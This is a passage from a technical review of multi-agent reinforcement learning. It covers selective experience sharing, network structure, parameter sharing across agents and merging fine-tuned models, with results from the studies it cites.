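|R + γ max Q(S′, a′) − Q(S, A)|

where γ is slightly below one and makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the new situation. If an agent expected a total of 2, received 1, and now expects 5 more with γ = 0.9, the error is |1 + 4.5 − 2| = 3.5. In the most successful version of SUPER, the agent shares an experience if its error ranks in the top tenth, or some other chosen fraction, of its last 1,500.

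Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested SUPER most thoroughly in three games. In Pursuit, several agents must corner a target together to earn any reward. Their total reward rose from 181.4 without sharing to 454.5 with SUPER. In Battle, where two teams fight each other, the team using SUPER improved its score from −19.0 to 5.5. In Adversarial-Pursuit, where the learning agents are the prey, SUPER raised their score from −719.8 to −506.3.

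To test whether the choice of experiences mattered, the researchers also tried sharing everything and sharing a small random fraction. In Pursuit and Battle, neither did significantly better than not sharing, so agents had to send the right experiences as well as fewer of them. In Pursuit, sharing between 1% and 10% of experiences worked best. The evidence from Adversarial-Pursuit was less clear and depended on how long the agents had trained.

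Sharing everything didn't help, which is a little unexpected because the agents already trained more often on the surprising experiences in their stores and could pass over the ordinary ones. But a store has limited space, and the peers' ordinary experiences may have displaced more useful ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

SUPER also depends on a shortcut: the sender judges how useful an experience will be to the receiver by how much it surprised the sender. This is reasonable if the agents see and do the same kinds of things, which SUPER requires. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't expect it to work if the agents' situations are entirely different. For example, a goalkeeper might learn little from the experiences that surprise a striker.

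### Why fully connected groups can get stuck

Relevant, high-quality information can still hurt a group if it spreads too quickly. Suppose ten agents each choose one of ten paths at random, and only one path leads to the best solution. The chance that at least one agent starts on that path is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If nine agents follow the tenth, the chance falls to 10%.

In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2023) let agents learn when to copy. A solution consisted of 15 yes-or-no choices, and the value of one choice could depend on others, so an agent could easily reach a solution that no single change would improve. At each of 200 steps, each of 100 agents saw the solutions and scores of three others picked at random. All the agents then used the same neural network to produce their next solutions.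 The researchers trained it to maximise the agents' individual scores.

The agents first searched at random. Then they learned to copy the most common solution, and later the best one they could see. Finally, they copied the best neighbour only if it scored higher than they did, and otherwise searched at random. This final strategy scored an average of 83.0, compared with 77.5 for the best of 12 strategies from earlier work. Ha and Jeong explain the return to random search by noting that if everyone copies, no one adds new solutions.

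MOSAIC's performance rule resembles this strategy because its agents also borrow only from peers that score higher. But each MOSAIC agent has its own task and keeps training on it, so the group is unlikely to settle on a single solution. That risk is greater when all the agents have the same task.

Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, using a system called SAPIENS. Ten agents each played their own copy of WordCraft, a game in which a player combines elements such as earth and water to create new ones. After an attempt, agents could send randomly chosen experiences to their neighbours. To vary who counted as a neighbour, the researchers linked every agent to all the others, arranged the agents in a ring, or placed them in a "small-world" network of local groups with a few long-range links. In a fourth arrangement, called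 dynamic, agents worked in pairs and occasionally visited other pairs.

In one task, agents could work along path A or path B, earning a larger reward at each level. Both paths eventually reached a dead end. The best solution was to go two levels along each path and combine the results, which opened a more rewarding path C. An agent that had learned to finish path A was already earning well and had little reason to stop early and try B.

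At least one agent found the best solution in 65% of trials with the dynamic network, 30% with the small-world network and 20% with the ring. The fully connected group never found it. Nisioti and colleagues modelled this task on earlier experiments in which partly connected groups of people were also more inventive.

The result is strong evidence that full connection can hurt, but weaker evidence that sharing through a dynamic network helps, because the dynamic group did not do significantly better in this task than ten agents that shared nothing. In a harder task, where only one of ten separate paths led to the best solution, the dynamic group was significantly more successful than every alternative, including no sharing.

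The researchers counted the distinct experiences in the agents' stores to see why the networks performed differently. In a simple task with only one path, the fully connected group had the most variety in each agent's store but the least across the group as a whole, because its agents had all seen much the same things. These agents also changed their course of action most often, which suggests that constantly receiving other agents' experience was disrupting their learning.

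Varied experience across the group was not enough by itself, however. In the task with ten paths, the small-world network had the most varied experience, but the dynamic network was more successful. A group also needs time to follow up on a promising path and a way to share what it finds. Pairs that sometimes visit one another provide both, which may be why larger groups did better when they were partly connected and worse when fully connected.

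Nisioti and colleagues also tried a rule close to SUPER's, in which agents were more likely to share the experiences that had the highest priority in their own training. Performance fell in every group that shared, but not among agents that didn't share. The results may differ because SUPER's agents play the same game together, so what surprises one may well be new to the others, while SAPIENS agents play separate copies and may be on different paths. Neither study tested this explanation, but both suggest judging an experience by its value to the receiver.

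### Programs that decide what to send

Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, took the receiver's needs into account when deciding what to share. They criticised earlier work for focusing mainly on which agents are linked. A fixed network passes on information regardless of what each agent already knows. They replaced the fixed network with a transmission protocol, a short program that checks every agent's knowledge at each step and selects which pieces to send to whom.

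Their test was a larger game of the same kind as WordCraft, with 720 elements to discover. Ten simulated players started with water, fire, earth and air and had 150 steps. Each player followed a formula that earlier research had found to predict people's choices in the game. The group's score was the number of different elements its players discovered in total.

A player could use the elements in a recipe it received for only one step, and it kept only what it made itself, so the group couldn't raise its score just by passing finished discoveries around. Each player could take in at most 20 recipes or failed attempts per step. If a protocol sent more, the simulation kept 20 at random.

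The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to write and improve the protocols. The model started with five simple protocols, including no sharing, random sharing up to the limit and a dynamic network like the one in SAPIENS. In each of 200 rounds, it wrote a new program, and the researchers' system scored it by the average result of 30 simulated games. After the first 50 rounds, the model mostly worked from promising earlier programs, either improving one or trying something different. The researchers ran the whole search five times.

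The five simple protocols all led to between 66 and 70 discoveries, so it made almost no difference whether players shared nothing, shared at random or used a network. The best protocols from the five searches beat the best simple one by 33% on average, and the top protocol beat it by 37%. Other network structures from the literature also led to far fewer discoveries than the protocols found by search.

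To check what caused the improvement, Colas and colleagues replayed 100 of the most successful protocols with random content. The same players still sent the same number of items to the same recipients at the same steps. The average score fell from 88 to 67, about the level of players that shared nothing. Across 997 protocols, the number of new items that players received had no correlation with the score.

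The successful protocols favoured sharing recent discoveries and elements that few players had. They also tended to send recipes for which the receiver owned exactly one of the two ingredients. A player with both might have found the combination anyway, but the message gave a player with only one access to the other. Some protocols also divided the players into specialist groups and increased sharing between the groups later in the game.

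Across the larger set of protocols, those that warned players about failed combinations they could otherwise have wasted a turn on tended to score lower, although one of the five winning protocols did this. Protocols that sent different information to each player also tended to do worse than those that sent the same well-chosen items widely. Selective sharing can therefore mean choosing carefully what to send, but sending it to almost everyone.

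The winning protocols also worked in games the search had not optimised them for. They beat the simple protocols by 17% with six players and by 49% with 20. When language models replaced the simulated players, the advantage was 16%. Larger groups have more to gain from good selection, probably because they have more information to fit into the same 20 places.

That limit of 20 makes the test less suitable for judging full sharing. Colas and colleagues imposed it to represent people's limited attention, and it ensures that a protocol can't succeed by broadcasting everything. Software agents without such a tight limit might take in every message and pick out the useful ones themselves. The protocols also need access to everything every agent knows. A company might arrange this for its own robots, but competing companies probably wouldn't. Players in this game also seek as many discoveries as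 possible, whereas agents in SAPIENS seek one best solution, which may be why networks alone made so little difference here.

### When sharing everything is the better choice

The case for sharing everything is stronger when time is short. In the MiniGrid test, MOORE's shared network reached half the maximum return in round 24, while MOSAIC took 90 rounds. MOSAIC passed MOORE after MOORE levelled off, but MOORE would still be the better choice for someone who had to stop after 30 rounds. The drawbacks of full sharing often appear late, once interference prevents further progress or the group has run out of new ideas.

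Full sharing is also less risky when a task has no dead end that looks promising. In the SAPIENS task with one path, almost all the systems found the solution, so they differed mainly in speed. A2C, in which ten workers send all their training updates to a single learner, was the fastest. It needed about 36,000 steps, while a single agent needed 648,000. Part of that gap comes from A2C's more efficient learning algorithm, since the fully connected SAPIENS group still needed 311,000. But on the task with two merging paths, A2C never found the best solution.

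Dense connections also helped in CoLLA and in the image-recognition tests. CoLLA's agents worked towards a single shared solution, so there was no better one for them to miss.

If agents have nearly the same job, choosing what to share may withhold useful information. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested teams whose agents all shared one set of weights. These teams did clearly better than SUPER in Adversarial-Pursuit and about equally well in Battle. They did much worse in Pursuit, where agents have to approach the target from different directions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues attribute this to the need for different behaviour, which is harder to learn when every agent runs the same policy.

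## What happens when a whole team runs on one set of weights?

A team that runs on one set of weights usually needs less experience to learn, but its agents tend to behave alike. Similar behavior helps when every agent should do the same thing and hurts when they must take different roles. Since 2021, researchers have found several ways to let agents differ while keeping most of the efficiency, and they can now partly predict from a team's reward whether the differences are worth having.

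With full parameter sharing, each agent feeds its own observations into a shared network and receives its own action. Every agent's experience updates the same weights. If ten agents each take 1,000 steps, the network trains on 10,000 steps, and engineers store one network instead of ten.

### Two robots and two sites

Suppose two identical robots must inspect two sites, one each, and both have the same observations. Because they run the same policy, each goes to the first site with the same probability p. They split up if robot 1 takes the first site and robot 2 the second, which has probability p(1 − p), or if they do the reverse, which is equally likely. The total is

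2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)²

which is never more than one half, however long the robots train. With separate policies they could split up every time, because robot 1 could always take the first site and robot 2 the second. Larger teams have worse odds. Four robots that share a policy and must cover four sites succeed at most 4!/4⁴ of the time, or 9.4%.

The limit applies only while nothing distinguishes the robots. If each robot starts closer to a different site, they can all follow the same rule, "go to the nearer site", and end up at different sites. Robots that meet at the same site can also choose again.

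Engineers often add a label to each agent's input, such as "robot 1" or "robot 2". In principle this removes the limit, because one network can then send robot 1 to the first site and robot 2 to the second.

### Why labels can fail

A large enough network can represent a different behaviour for every label, but training may not find those behaviours. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two games in which agents repeatedly chose actions and could see everyone's previous choices. In the first game, agents were rewarded for choosing different actions. An agent earned 1 if nobody else chose its action, and 1/k if k agents chose it. In the second, agents earned 1 only if they all chose the same action. The table shows the average reward.

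| Agents | Must differ: separate networks | Must differ: one network | Must differ: one network with labels | Must match: separate networks | Must match: one network | Must match: one network with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

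In the first game, the unlabelled network scored about 1/n with n agents, the score when every agent chooses the same action. Labels helped only a little. Agents choosing at random would average 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or 0.64 for 16 agents. The labelled team of 16 did far worse than that, and the 16 separate networks only matched it. The separate networks didn't all choose the same action, but they hadn't learned to divide the actions among themselves.

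Labels can fail because the agents' training updates conflict. If two robots see the same thing but need different actions, training makes the same action more likely for one and less likely for the other. Both updates change many of the same weights, so they partly cancel out. Tessera and colleagues compared the directions of the agents' updates and found this conflict when the network received labels and observations together. When they removed the observations, the conflict almost vanished and teams of every size scored higher. This helped identify the cause, but most tasks need observations, so removing them isn't a general solution.

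A larger network doesn't solve the problem either. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) used a game in which agents had to reach the landmark of their own colour but couldn't see their colour. The labelled network performed much worse with only three colours, even when the researchers enlarged it in proportion to the number of colours.

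### Grouping agents by ability and goal

Christianos and colleagues' remedy, Selective Parameter Sharing, gives each group of similar agents its own network. The method first has the agents act at random to collect data for grouping them. An encoder turns each agent's label into a short code, and a decoder uses this code, along with what the agent observed and did, to predict the agent's next observation and reward. The decoder doesn't receive the label itself, so the code must capture how that agent's abilities and goals differ from those of others. A standard clustering algorithm then groups agents with similar codes.

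The table shows the best total rewards the teams reached in five of the tests. Higher is better, so −372 beats −401.

| Task | Agents (types) | Separate networks | One network per group | One network | One network with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured landmarks | 30 (5) | −401 | −372 | −1,438 | −547 |
| Coloured landmarks, different sensors | 200 (4) | Too costly to run | −2,523 | −6,825 | −4,086 |
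| Warehouse deliveries | 16 (2) | 0.33 | 32.27 | 1.03 | 21.30 |
| Foraging | 12 (3) | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| StarCraft battle | 10 (3) | 72 | 179 | 129 | 168 |

Sharing both helped and hurt in the warehouse task. A robot earned a reward only when it delivered a requested shelf of the right colour, so robots that learned alone rarely had any success to learn from. A single network could learn from every robot's successes, but without labels it couldn't distinguish between robots that should carry different colours. Grouping solved both problems and performed best, followed by the labelled network, whose results varied widely between runs. In the landmark game, where rewards were frequent, separate networks did nearly as well as grouped ones.

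Grouping doesn't help the two robots at the two sites. They have the same abilities and goal, so they end up in the same group with the same policy. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that grouping agents again after some training might reveal different roles.

### Rewarding agents for being recognisable

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with identical agents by rewarding each one for behaviour that identifies it. The extra reward approximates the mutual information between an agent's label and its trajectory τ, the sequence of things it observes and does:

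I(τ; label) = H(τ) − H(τ | label)

H(τ) is the uncertainty about what an agent will do, and H(τ | label) is the uncertainty that remains once its label is known. If both robots always choose the first site, both terms are zero. If each flips a coin, both terms are one bit, so the difference is again zero. But if robot 1 always takes the first site and robot 2 always takes the second, H(τ) is one bit, because either site is equally likely when the label is unknown, and H(τ | label) is zero. The difference is one bit, the largest possible, so the extra reward favours a stable division of labour.

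The researchers also gave each agent a small network of its own. An agent estimates the value of an action as Q = Q_shared + Q_own, and training penalises large values of Q_own, so the agent has an incentive to depart from the shared estimate only where the benefit outweighs the penalty. In one test, four agents started in a central room and collected dots from four outer rooms. Their own networks had the most influence in the central room and the corridors, where the agents needed to separate. The shared network had more influence in the outer rooms, where they all searched in much the same way.

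The method did better than four others in three football scenarios and on four of the hardest StarCraft maps. On one of those maps, six identical units faced 24 enemies. One unit learned to lure most of the enemies away and died doing so, while the other five defeated the rest.

However, unlimited diversity hurt performance, which fell to about the level of a rival method when the researchers removed the penalty. The full method brought no clear gain on two easier maps, which Li, Wang and colleagues attribute to a need for uniform behaviour.

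### Subnetworks inside one network

Grouping agents still requires one network for each type. *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) keeps the grouping step but fits all the groups into one network. Its method, AdaPS, converts each group's average code into a mask that switches off some of the network's neurons. AdaPS fixes the masks and trains the weights, whereas agents in MOSAIC train their masks and leave the backbone frozen. Groups share what they learn wherever their masks overlap.

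For 30 agents of three types, AdaPS needed no more weights than a single shared network, while grouped networks needed three times as many and separate networks 30 times as many. AdaPS earned the highest reward in the foraging game and came close to separate networks in the landmark game. In the warehouse, it did about as well as every method except the unlabelled network. Its clearest advantage was therefore that it saved memory. AdaPS still gives identical robots the same mask, so it doesn't solve the two-site problem.

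In *Prism*, Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) break the shared weights down into a set of patterns, each with a strength. All the agents use the same patterns, but each learns its own mask on the strengths. They report competitive performance with better use of resources.

Tessera and colleagues' remedy is a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. It generates each agent's policy from the agent's label alone, and the policy then processes the observations, so labels and observations stay separate. In a game that required four different roles, this method performed as well as separate networks and better than a shared network that was given the labels and had as many weights as the hypernetwork. It also did about as well as ordinary sharing in battles that called for similar behaviour. For a small team, the hypernetwork needs more weights than separate networks do, but its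 size hardly grows as agents are added.

### When full, partial or no sharing wins

In *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried to identify which tasks call for less sharing. They trained agents without sharing and recorded how often each agent chose each action over a period of time. They measured role diversity as the average difference in these frequencies between pairs of agents. They then compared three levels of sharing on the same tasks.

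The table shows five StarCraft battles in order of role diversity. The codes give the number and type of units on each side. The last three columns show how much reward the team gained after the three versions began to diverge.

| Battle | Role diversity | No sharing | Partial sharing | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4m_vs_3z | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| 2m | 12.2 | 11.1 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
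| 4m_vs_4z | 19.3 | 12.7 | 14.7 | 8.4 |
| 1c1s1z_vs_1c1s3z | 22.0 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_5z | 22.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.1 |

Full sharing did well where agents behaved alike, and no sharing did best where they differed most. Five battles are too few to establish a reliable threshold, and some of the gaps are small. Still, in 4m_vs_4z, full sharing did worst even though all four agents were the same type of unit, so engineers can't tell how much to share just by checking whether the agents are identical.

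Hu and colleagues also analysed the trade-off mathematically. If each of n agents collects N samples, the error from limited data shrinks roughly as 1/√N when they learn separately and as 1/√(nN) when they pool their samples. Sixteen agents that pool their samples have about a quarter of the error they would have separately. But sharing adds a bias, which depends on how far each agent's ideal value estimates differ from the best common ones. More data doesn't reduce this bias, so sharing should help most early in training, and separate networks may perform better later if the task needs different roles.

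Role diversity is more useful for diagnosis than for planning, because researchers must train a team before they can measure it. It also changes during a task. In one battle, agents first spread out to find good positions, then attacked the same enemy, and later scattered again.

### Predicting when different behaviour pays

In the work from 2021 to 2023, researchers mostly looked for ways to make agents differ. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, asked when a team benefits from having agents that differ. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among M tasks. One function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another combines the task scores into the team's reward. Amir and colleagues compare the best team whose members all divide their effort the same way with the best team whose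 members can divide it differently.

Each of the two sites needs only one robot, so a site's score is the most effort that any single robot puts into it. Both sites matter, so the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. Identical robots get a reward of at most ½, by splitting their effort evenly between the sites, while robots that each specialise in a different site get 1. With M sites and at least M robots, the gain from specialising is (M − 1)/M, or three quarters for four sites.

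Small changes to the reward remove this gain. If covering any one site is enough, all the robots can go to the same place. Specialising also doesn't help if a site counts only when every robot works on it, or if a site's score is the robots' average effort and each robot can divide its time between sites. If each robot must instead pick a single site, identical robots all pick the same one and leave the other uncovered, so specialising helps again.

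More generally, Amir and colleagues proved that whether a team benefits from agents behaving differently depends on how a task's score changes when the same total effort comes from fewer agents. If concentrating the effort always raises the score, and each task's score adds to the reward, the team gets a higher reward when agents behave differently, unless the best uniform plan puts everyone on one task. Behaving differently never raises the reward if spreading the effort evenly always scores at least as well.

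In a simulated one-step game with four agents and four tasks, the gains that agents learned to achieve matched the theory's formulas exactly. The theory also correctly predicted which rewards would favour teams with separate networks in simulated navigation, tag and football. When the researchers let an algorithm adjust the reward in the navigation task to maximise that advantage, it arrived at the kind of reward the theory had identified.

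Agents that shared a network learned to behave differently when they could sense one another, and separate networks then no longer had an advantage. For example, a robot that sees its partner heading for the first site can take the second. Giving agents better information may therefore work as well as giving them separate networks. The theory covers the reward but not how the environment responds to the agents' actions, and Amir and colleagues leave open how the two interact.

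Other recent methods adjust the amount of sharing during training instead of fixing it beforehand. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that periodically measures how much agents differ and regroups them. In *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each policy is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and the method scales the individual part according to the team's performance. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes generating new adapters for a shared policy when something important changes, such as the make-up of the team. This approach would suit tasks like Hu and colleagues' battle, where agents need different roles only some of the time.

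### Language-model teams

Parameter sharing is also common among language-model agents. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes a single policy for all agents as the predominant approach. In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one model rewrites search queries, selects documents and writes answers, with a different prompt identifying each role, as an agent label would. The shared model outperformed earlier systems without parameter sharing, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

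In a closer comparison, *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained a searcher and an answer generator on the model Qwen3-8B, using either one adapter for both roles or one for each. The shared adapter was slightly better early in training, but the separate adapters finished ahead. Hu and colleagues' analysis predicts this pattern for agents with different roles.

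However, separate policies don't guarantee that a team is worth training. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compared three kinds of team on math and coding tasks, using models of three sizes. Only one kind did better than a single agent trained within the same structure, and only when each role had its own policy. That team's evaluator learned when to ask for another attempt, and its generator learned to complete those attempts.

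The same experiments suggest that researchers can mistake a training problem for a limit of sharing. When all roles shared one policy, those that solved the problems learned slowly because of how the training algorithm weighted each role's outputs. After the researchers changed the weighting, the shared policy learned as fast as the separate ones and reached the same peak, but then declined as they did.

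## Can separately trained models be combined by merging their weights?

Engineers can often merge separately trained models into one if the models started from the same weights and those weights have not diverged too far. In a benchmark of language models with 2 to 9 billion weights, merged models kept between 83% and 90% of the performance of the specialist models they combined, on average, depending on the merging method. A single model trained on all the data usually does better than a merged model on the specialists' own tasks, and the best single specialist sometimes does too. Simply averaging the weights can fail completely when the specialists have trained for a long time on different material, and keeping their parts separate then works much better.

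Unlike parameter sharing, merging needs only the finished weights, so it suits agents that can't train together.

### Adding up the changes

Most merging methods use an idea from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). Suppose engineers take a model with weights θ₀ and fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on one task, until its weights are θ₁. The task vector is the difference, τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀, which has one entry for every weight. To merge n models, engineers add a weighted sum of their task vectors to the starting weights:

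θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ

If every λ is 1/n, the result is the average of the models' weights. A negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction from training and makes the model worse at a task, which is useful for removing unwanted behaviour.

Suppose a network has only three weights. Fine-tuning on doors changes them by (0.4, −0.2, 0), and fine-tuning on drawers changes them by (−0.4, −0.1, 0.3). The average change is (0, −0.15, 0.15). The second weight still decreases because it decreased in both models. The third weight changed only in the drawer model, so averaging halves its change. The first weight changed the most in both models, but in opposite directions, so it returns to its starting value. Using the same larger λ for both models wouldn't help, because those two changes cancel at any scale.

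TIES-Merging, which dates from 2023, tries to reduce this interference in three steps:

1. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes. The sign of the total is the winning sign.
3. Average only the changes that have the winning sign.

In the example, the changes to the first weight are equal and opposite, so neither sign wins. Suppose instead that the drawer specialist had changed it by −0.3. If the first step keeps each model's two largest changes, the task vectors become (0.4, −0.2, 0) and (−0.3, 0, 0.3), and the merged change is (0.4, −0.2, 0.3). The surviving changes keep their full size, but the drawer specialist's change to the first weight is lost. With two models, TIES keeps the larger change wherever the signs conflict, as *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon,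 2026) points out, but the larger change isn't necessarily the more important one.

### Why the models need a common starting point

The neurons in a network have no natural order, so two networks can do the same thing with their neurons in different places. Suppose two networks each receive positive numbers x and y and compute x − y using two neurons. In network A, the first neuron passes on x, the second passes on y, and the output is the first minus the second. In network B, the first neuron passes on y, the second passes on x, and the output is the second minus the first. Averaging the two networks' weights makes both neurons pass on (x + y)/2 and sets both output weights to zero, so the merged network always outputs zero.

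Models fine-tuned from the same starting model largely avoid this problem because their neurons begin in the same places. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) explain in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* that engineers first have to match up the neurons of models with different starting points. If the architectures differ, the weights can't be averaged because they don't correspond one to one. MOSAIC's common backbone avoids both problems.

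Models with a common ancestor don't always merge well. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat, which both descend from Llama 2 but perform much worse when merged. They say differences in architecture and in how models split text into pieces may make related models incompatible.

A shared starting point also doesn't explain why adding task vectors works so well. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) attribute this to "weight disentanglement", which roughly means that each task vector changes how the model handles its own task and has little effect on the others.

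### How much of the specialists' performance survives

He and colleagues ran one of the most controlled tests of merging language models. From each of eight versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, they fine-tuned five separate specialists, one each for instruction following, maths, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. They then merged each set of five and divided the merged model's score on each task by the matching specialist's score.

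The table shows the average result in per cent for four of the methods. Localize-and-Stitch finds the weights that matter most for each specialist's task and adds only the changes in those weights to the starting model. "Instruct" models had learned to follow instructions before the researchers fine-tuned them.

| Starting model | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | Localize-and-Stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
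| Gemma 2 2B | 66.4 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 76.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 89.9 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.0 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 94.4 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 98.3 | 104.6 | 101.1 | 100.1 |
| Average | 83.1 | 87.2 | 84.8 | 89.7 |

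The starting model mattered more than the merging method. Merging worked better with larger models and with Instruct models. He et al. suggest that small models have less room for several tasks at once, and that specialists made from an Instruct model stay closer together because they share more of their training. Several of these researchers also developed Localize-and-Stitch, the best-performing method.

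These percentages somewhat overstate how well merging works, because the starting model can already do part of each task. If the starting model reaches 80% of the specialist's score, a merged model at 90% has kept only half of what fine-tuning added.

*Command A* (2025) reports smaller losses for a much larger model, with 111 billion weights, that Cohere built by merging specialists. Merging with a simple weighted average lowered performance by only 1.8% on average compared with the specialists, with the largest drop in coding. At this size, large changes in how much each specialist contributed usually affected performance in a domain by only 2–3%.

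### Merging compared with training on all the data

He and colleagues also trained single models on the data for all five domains. These models generally did better than the merged ones within those domains, particularly when the tasks didn't conflict and the researchers could balance the data. But merged models kept more of the starting model's other abilities, such as reading comprehension and translation, probably because merging kept their weights closer to the original weights. Merging doesn't save much training, since training five specialists takes about as much computation as training one model on all the data. Its main advantages are that teams can work independently and don't have to share their data.

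McClendon made the same comparison for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Starting from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, he trained two specialists, one on easy tasks in simulated apps and one on harder tasks, and a third agent on both. On 168 new tasks, the starting model succeeded in 6.6%, while the specialists, the agents made by merging their weights, and the jointly trained agent succeeded in 12–16%. None of the differences between the trained agents was statistically significant.

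That isn't strong evidence that merging is as good as joint training. Each trained agent succeeded in fewer than 30 tasks, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. When McClendon gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, the merged agents did worse than the others.

The choice of merging method also made almost no difference. The specialists' task vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.10, so McClendon argues that TIES had little to separate. He also tried a version of RAM, a method from *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), which argues that existing methods aren't well suited to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

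RAM averages the changes to a weight only if several agents changed it. If only one did, RAM keeps the change at full size or enlarges it, so the drawer specialist's 0.3 would not shrink to 0.15. This should help when agents change different weights. RAM was designed for coding, tool-use and memory agents that had each changed between 3.2% and 54.3% of their weights. McClendon instead trained adapters, which changed many of the same weights in both agents.

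### Merging models found online

Public collections contain thousands of fine-tuned models, many of uncertain quality. Hitit and colleagues took 12 fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and tested merges of these versions on 16 benchmarks of general ability.

Hitit and colleagues merged all 12 versions by task arithmetic, which raised average accuracy 1.0 percentage point above that of the starting models. TIES raised it by only 0.1 points, and two newer methods that rework the main directions of change in the weights lowered it by 2.4 and 5.4 points. They suggest that the newer methods moved the weights too far from the starting model.

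Task arithmetic also beat the best of the 12 versions for three of the four starting models, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, the best version was unusually good and beat the merged model by 0.6 points. For both Qwen models, even the best fine-tuned version was worse than the starting model, so beating it is less impressive. These benchmarks also measure general ability rather than the tasks the models were fine-tuned for.

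Adapters are easier to share than whole models. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a matrix of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + sBA, where s sets the strength. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers for that matrix, compared with 16.8 million in W. The added term sBA is a task vector, so engineers can merge adapters the same way they merge models.

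LoraHub, an early merging method, picks adapters at random from a collection and gives each a coefficient. It uses a few examples of the new task to search for coefficients that work well. This resembles MOSAIC's borrowing, except that the agent uses examples to decide how much to take from each source.

Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, tested this approach on 958 adapters that people had uploaded for Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 62 tasks, they used 100 examples to set the coefficients. Merging improved on the starting model but was little better than training a new adapter on the same examples.

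They then merged the new adapter with others. Their choice of adapters hardly mattered, and adapters filled with random numbers worked about as well as trained ones. This suggests that most of the small benefit came from making the new adapter less likely to overfit its 100 examples, not from knowledge in the borrowed ones. But knowledge did transfer when the researchers deliberately trained adapters on closely related tasks. An agent is therefore more likely to benefit from a few relevant adapters than from a large miscellaneous collection.

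### Too many models or too much training

Each additional model tends to improve performance less than the one before. In *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged between 2 and 10 adapters using two methods that search for good combinations. Performance mostly levelled off at four to six adapters. With one method, accuracy on a common-sense test rose from 64.5% with two adapters to 71.1% with six, then fell to 69.9% with ten.

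Wang and colleagues explain this by treating each model's changes as random, with variance σ² and correlation ρ between models. The average of n models then has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging can't remove the first part, σ²ρ. Four models remove 75% of the second part and ten remove 90%, so the last six add little. The formula doesn't account for what the models have learned, so it is more useful for explaining why gains shrink than for predicting how many models to merge. Hitit and colleagues found that accuracy with task arithmetic kept rising up to 12 models, but nearly three quarters of the gain came from the first six.

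Evidence is mixed on how similar the tasks should be. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that merged models keep their abilities most reliably when the tasks are related and the models are similar in size. Yet on Wang and colleagues' two physics tests, merging adapters from different sciences worked better than merging two from the same science. These findings may be compatible, since physics and chemistry are closely related but different enough to add something new.

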